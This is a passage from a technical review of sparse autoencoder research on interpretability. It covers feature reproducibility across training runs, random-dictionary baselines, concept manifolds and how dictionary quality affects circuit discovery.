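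A circuit for subject-verb agreement probably relies mostly on stable features, because grammatical number is common and abstract. A circuit that depends on particular names or word fragments is more likely to rely on unstable ones. But Gerasimov and colleagues averaged the loss over ordinary text, and a feature that barely affects that average can still be essential on the few prompts of one task.

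Features from two dictionaries can have matching directions and still do different things. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ablated a feature, then separately ablated its partner from another run, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. Both models were image encoders, so the rates may differ for language models.

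The reason lies in when the features are active. Li writes the squared difference between what the two features add to the layer, relative to the size of the first, as

difference = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

The term c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ measures how similarly the features are active across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions are identical and the strengths are equal (c = r = 1) but ρ is 0.8, the difference is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, which is above Li's limit of 0.25. The difference can be computed without running the later layers, and it correctly predicted the result of the full test for at least 98.7 percent of pairs in each setting.

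Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and the same reconstruction accuracy and still activate different features on the same input. They then changed the TopK SAE by allowing features to take negative strengths, adding a training term that discourages overlap between features that might be active together, and replacing the single linear encoder with one that works in several steps.

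On artificial data, the changes nearly solved the problem. In the simplest case, the overlap between the features that two runs activated on the same input rose from 0.11 to 0.997, where 1 means identical sets. These are the results for layer 12 of Pythia-160M, where 40 features are active on each token:

| Version | Overlap of active features | Roughly how many of the 40 agree | Reconstruction error |
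|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.40 | 23 | 0.166 |
| With negative strengths | 0.63 | 31 | 0.177 |
| Also with less overlap between features | 0.53 | 28 | 0.179 |
| Also with the multi-step encoder | 0.38 | 22 | 0.148 |

Allowing negative strengths helped a good deal. The full version, which did best on artificial data, had the lowest reconstruction error but was slightly less reproducible than the ordinary SAE, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to difficulties in optimization. On an image model, the version without the multi-step encoder was the most reproducible. The gains on real activations are therefore partial, and even in the best case for Pythia, about a quarter of the active features still differed between runs.

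### Random dictionaries as a baseline

If an SAE with random parts scores as well as a fully trained one, the score can't show that training found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data and on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One baseline froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder. A third trained the decoder directions but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting value.

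On four standard tests, the baselines came close to trained SAEs:

| Test | Baselines | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a named concept with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one attribute of the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This is a serious problem for the tests, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs learn nothing. The third baseline is less constrained than it seems. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a perpendicular component of 0.6 times its length, which is a large change in a space with 2,304 dimensions. The first baseline, like the one Makelov and colleagues used on IOI, still learns when each random direction should be active. With more than 73,000 directions, an encoder can find some that correlate with almost any concept.

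Reproducibility tests separate trained dictionaries from random ones much better than interpretability scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although automated interpretability scores could still be high. In Li's test, no pair passed when the second SAE had random directions. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that a circuit node is part of the model's mechanism, and recovering the same node from a second dictionary is better evidence.

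A random dictionary of the same width would also be a useful baseline for circuits. Feature circuits have few nodes partly because there are many candidate features to choose from, and this baseline would show how much of the reduction comes from that.

### Concepts that are not single directions

Some concepts don't seem to fit the assumption that a feature is a single direction. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in the Mistral and Llama models. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that many concepts lie on manifolds, curved surfaces with few dimensions, where nearby points represent similar values.

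In their framework, an SAE can represent such a surface either with a small group of features that act as shared coordinates for the whole surface, or with features that each respond to one region. In practice, they found a fragmented mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post about the same research, gives the example of temperature, where a feature for cold weather is active at one end of a curve and a feature for extreme heat is active at the other.

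Suppose a model stores temperature as a point on a half-circle in two dimensions, with freezing at an angle of 0 degrees and boiling at 180. Three features, pointing towards the two ends and the middle, are enough to give the coordinates of any point. A dictionary with a feature every 30 degrees has seven. Each has a clear label, but no single feature represents temperature as a whole. A circuit for "is it hotter than yesterday?" then needs all seven nodes and the connections among them to describe what might be one simple operation on an angle.

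The steps also leave an error. A temperature halfway between two features is 15 degrees from each, so if only one is active, the reconstruction misses about 7 percent of the activation's squared length. Steps of 15 degrees would reduce this to under 2 percent but would need 13 features. A wider dictionary can make the error nodes smaller, but it adds feature nodes.

Concepts like this could also explain some of the differences between training runs. The half-circle doesn't determine where the seven features should sit, so another run could place them 10 degrees further along and do just as well. Gerasimov and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity. Their unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same subspace in every run.

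They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions of a 32-dimensional space and 20 more lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Those 20 were ordinary sparse directions crowded into too few dimensions, so the effect doesn't require curvature. Gerasimov and colleagues note that the experiment shows a possible mechanism and doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

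If the unit the model uses is a plane or a curve, a circuit should have one node for the whole group of features. Goodfire takes a step toward this by clustering SAE features that tend to be active in related patterns and examining the space each cluster spans. In Llama 3.1 8B, this method found several curved structures without using labels. Goodfire doesn't consider this the most efficient approach and is developing SAE-like models to find such structures directly.

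### Bad training or a wrong assumption?

Experiments with artificial data can show whether a failure comes from training, because the researchers choose the true features. Chanin and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both used features that were sparse directions, yet SAEs failed to recover them, so those failures come from training. The absorption that Chanin and colleagues found lowers the loss, so avoiding it requires a different objective. But in the equal-frequency version of Korznikov and colleagues' data, a better training method was enough: a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the directions, while three other types recovered almost none.

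The encoder may be another weak point. Shi and colleagues review the theory of recovering features from a crowded space. To recover every possible combination of features, a single linear map needs a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of the number of features. Searching for the sparsest explanation can require far fewer dimensions. An ordinary SAE encoder is much closer to the single linear map, so Nelson and colleagues replaced it.

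On real activations, the evidence suggests that the assumption itself is part of the problem. The nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues measured in the middle layers didn't shrink as dictionaries got wider, and a better search for the active features hardly changed it. More training doesn't remove instability either. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, as training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8 percent. These results don't prove that the missing structure is curved, but they make it unlikely that larger dictionaries and longer training will be enough.

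### Do better dictionaries give better circuits?

So far, widening dictionaries has done little to improve circuits, as measured by the size of Arora and colleagues' agreement circuits or the consistency that Li and Subramani measured. We would expect both results if greater width mainly reduces reconstruction error while increasing feature splitting and absorption.

Changing the dictionary's training data or prediction target has helped more, as the task-trained SAEs on IOI and the cross-layer transcoders showed. Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of dictionary quality, because the task-trained SAEs also used knowledge of the task and the transcoders define a feature differently.

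Gerasimov and colleagues offer a way to test the effect of reproducibility separately from other aspects of dictionary quality. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built new dictionaries of the original size from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones, contained far fewer unstable features, and performed competitively on *SAEBench*. Building circuits for the same behavior from a pooled dictionary and an ordinary one would show whether unstable features make circuits larger or less faithful, or only make them differ from run to run.
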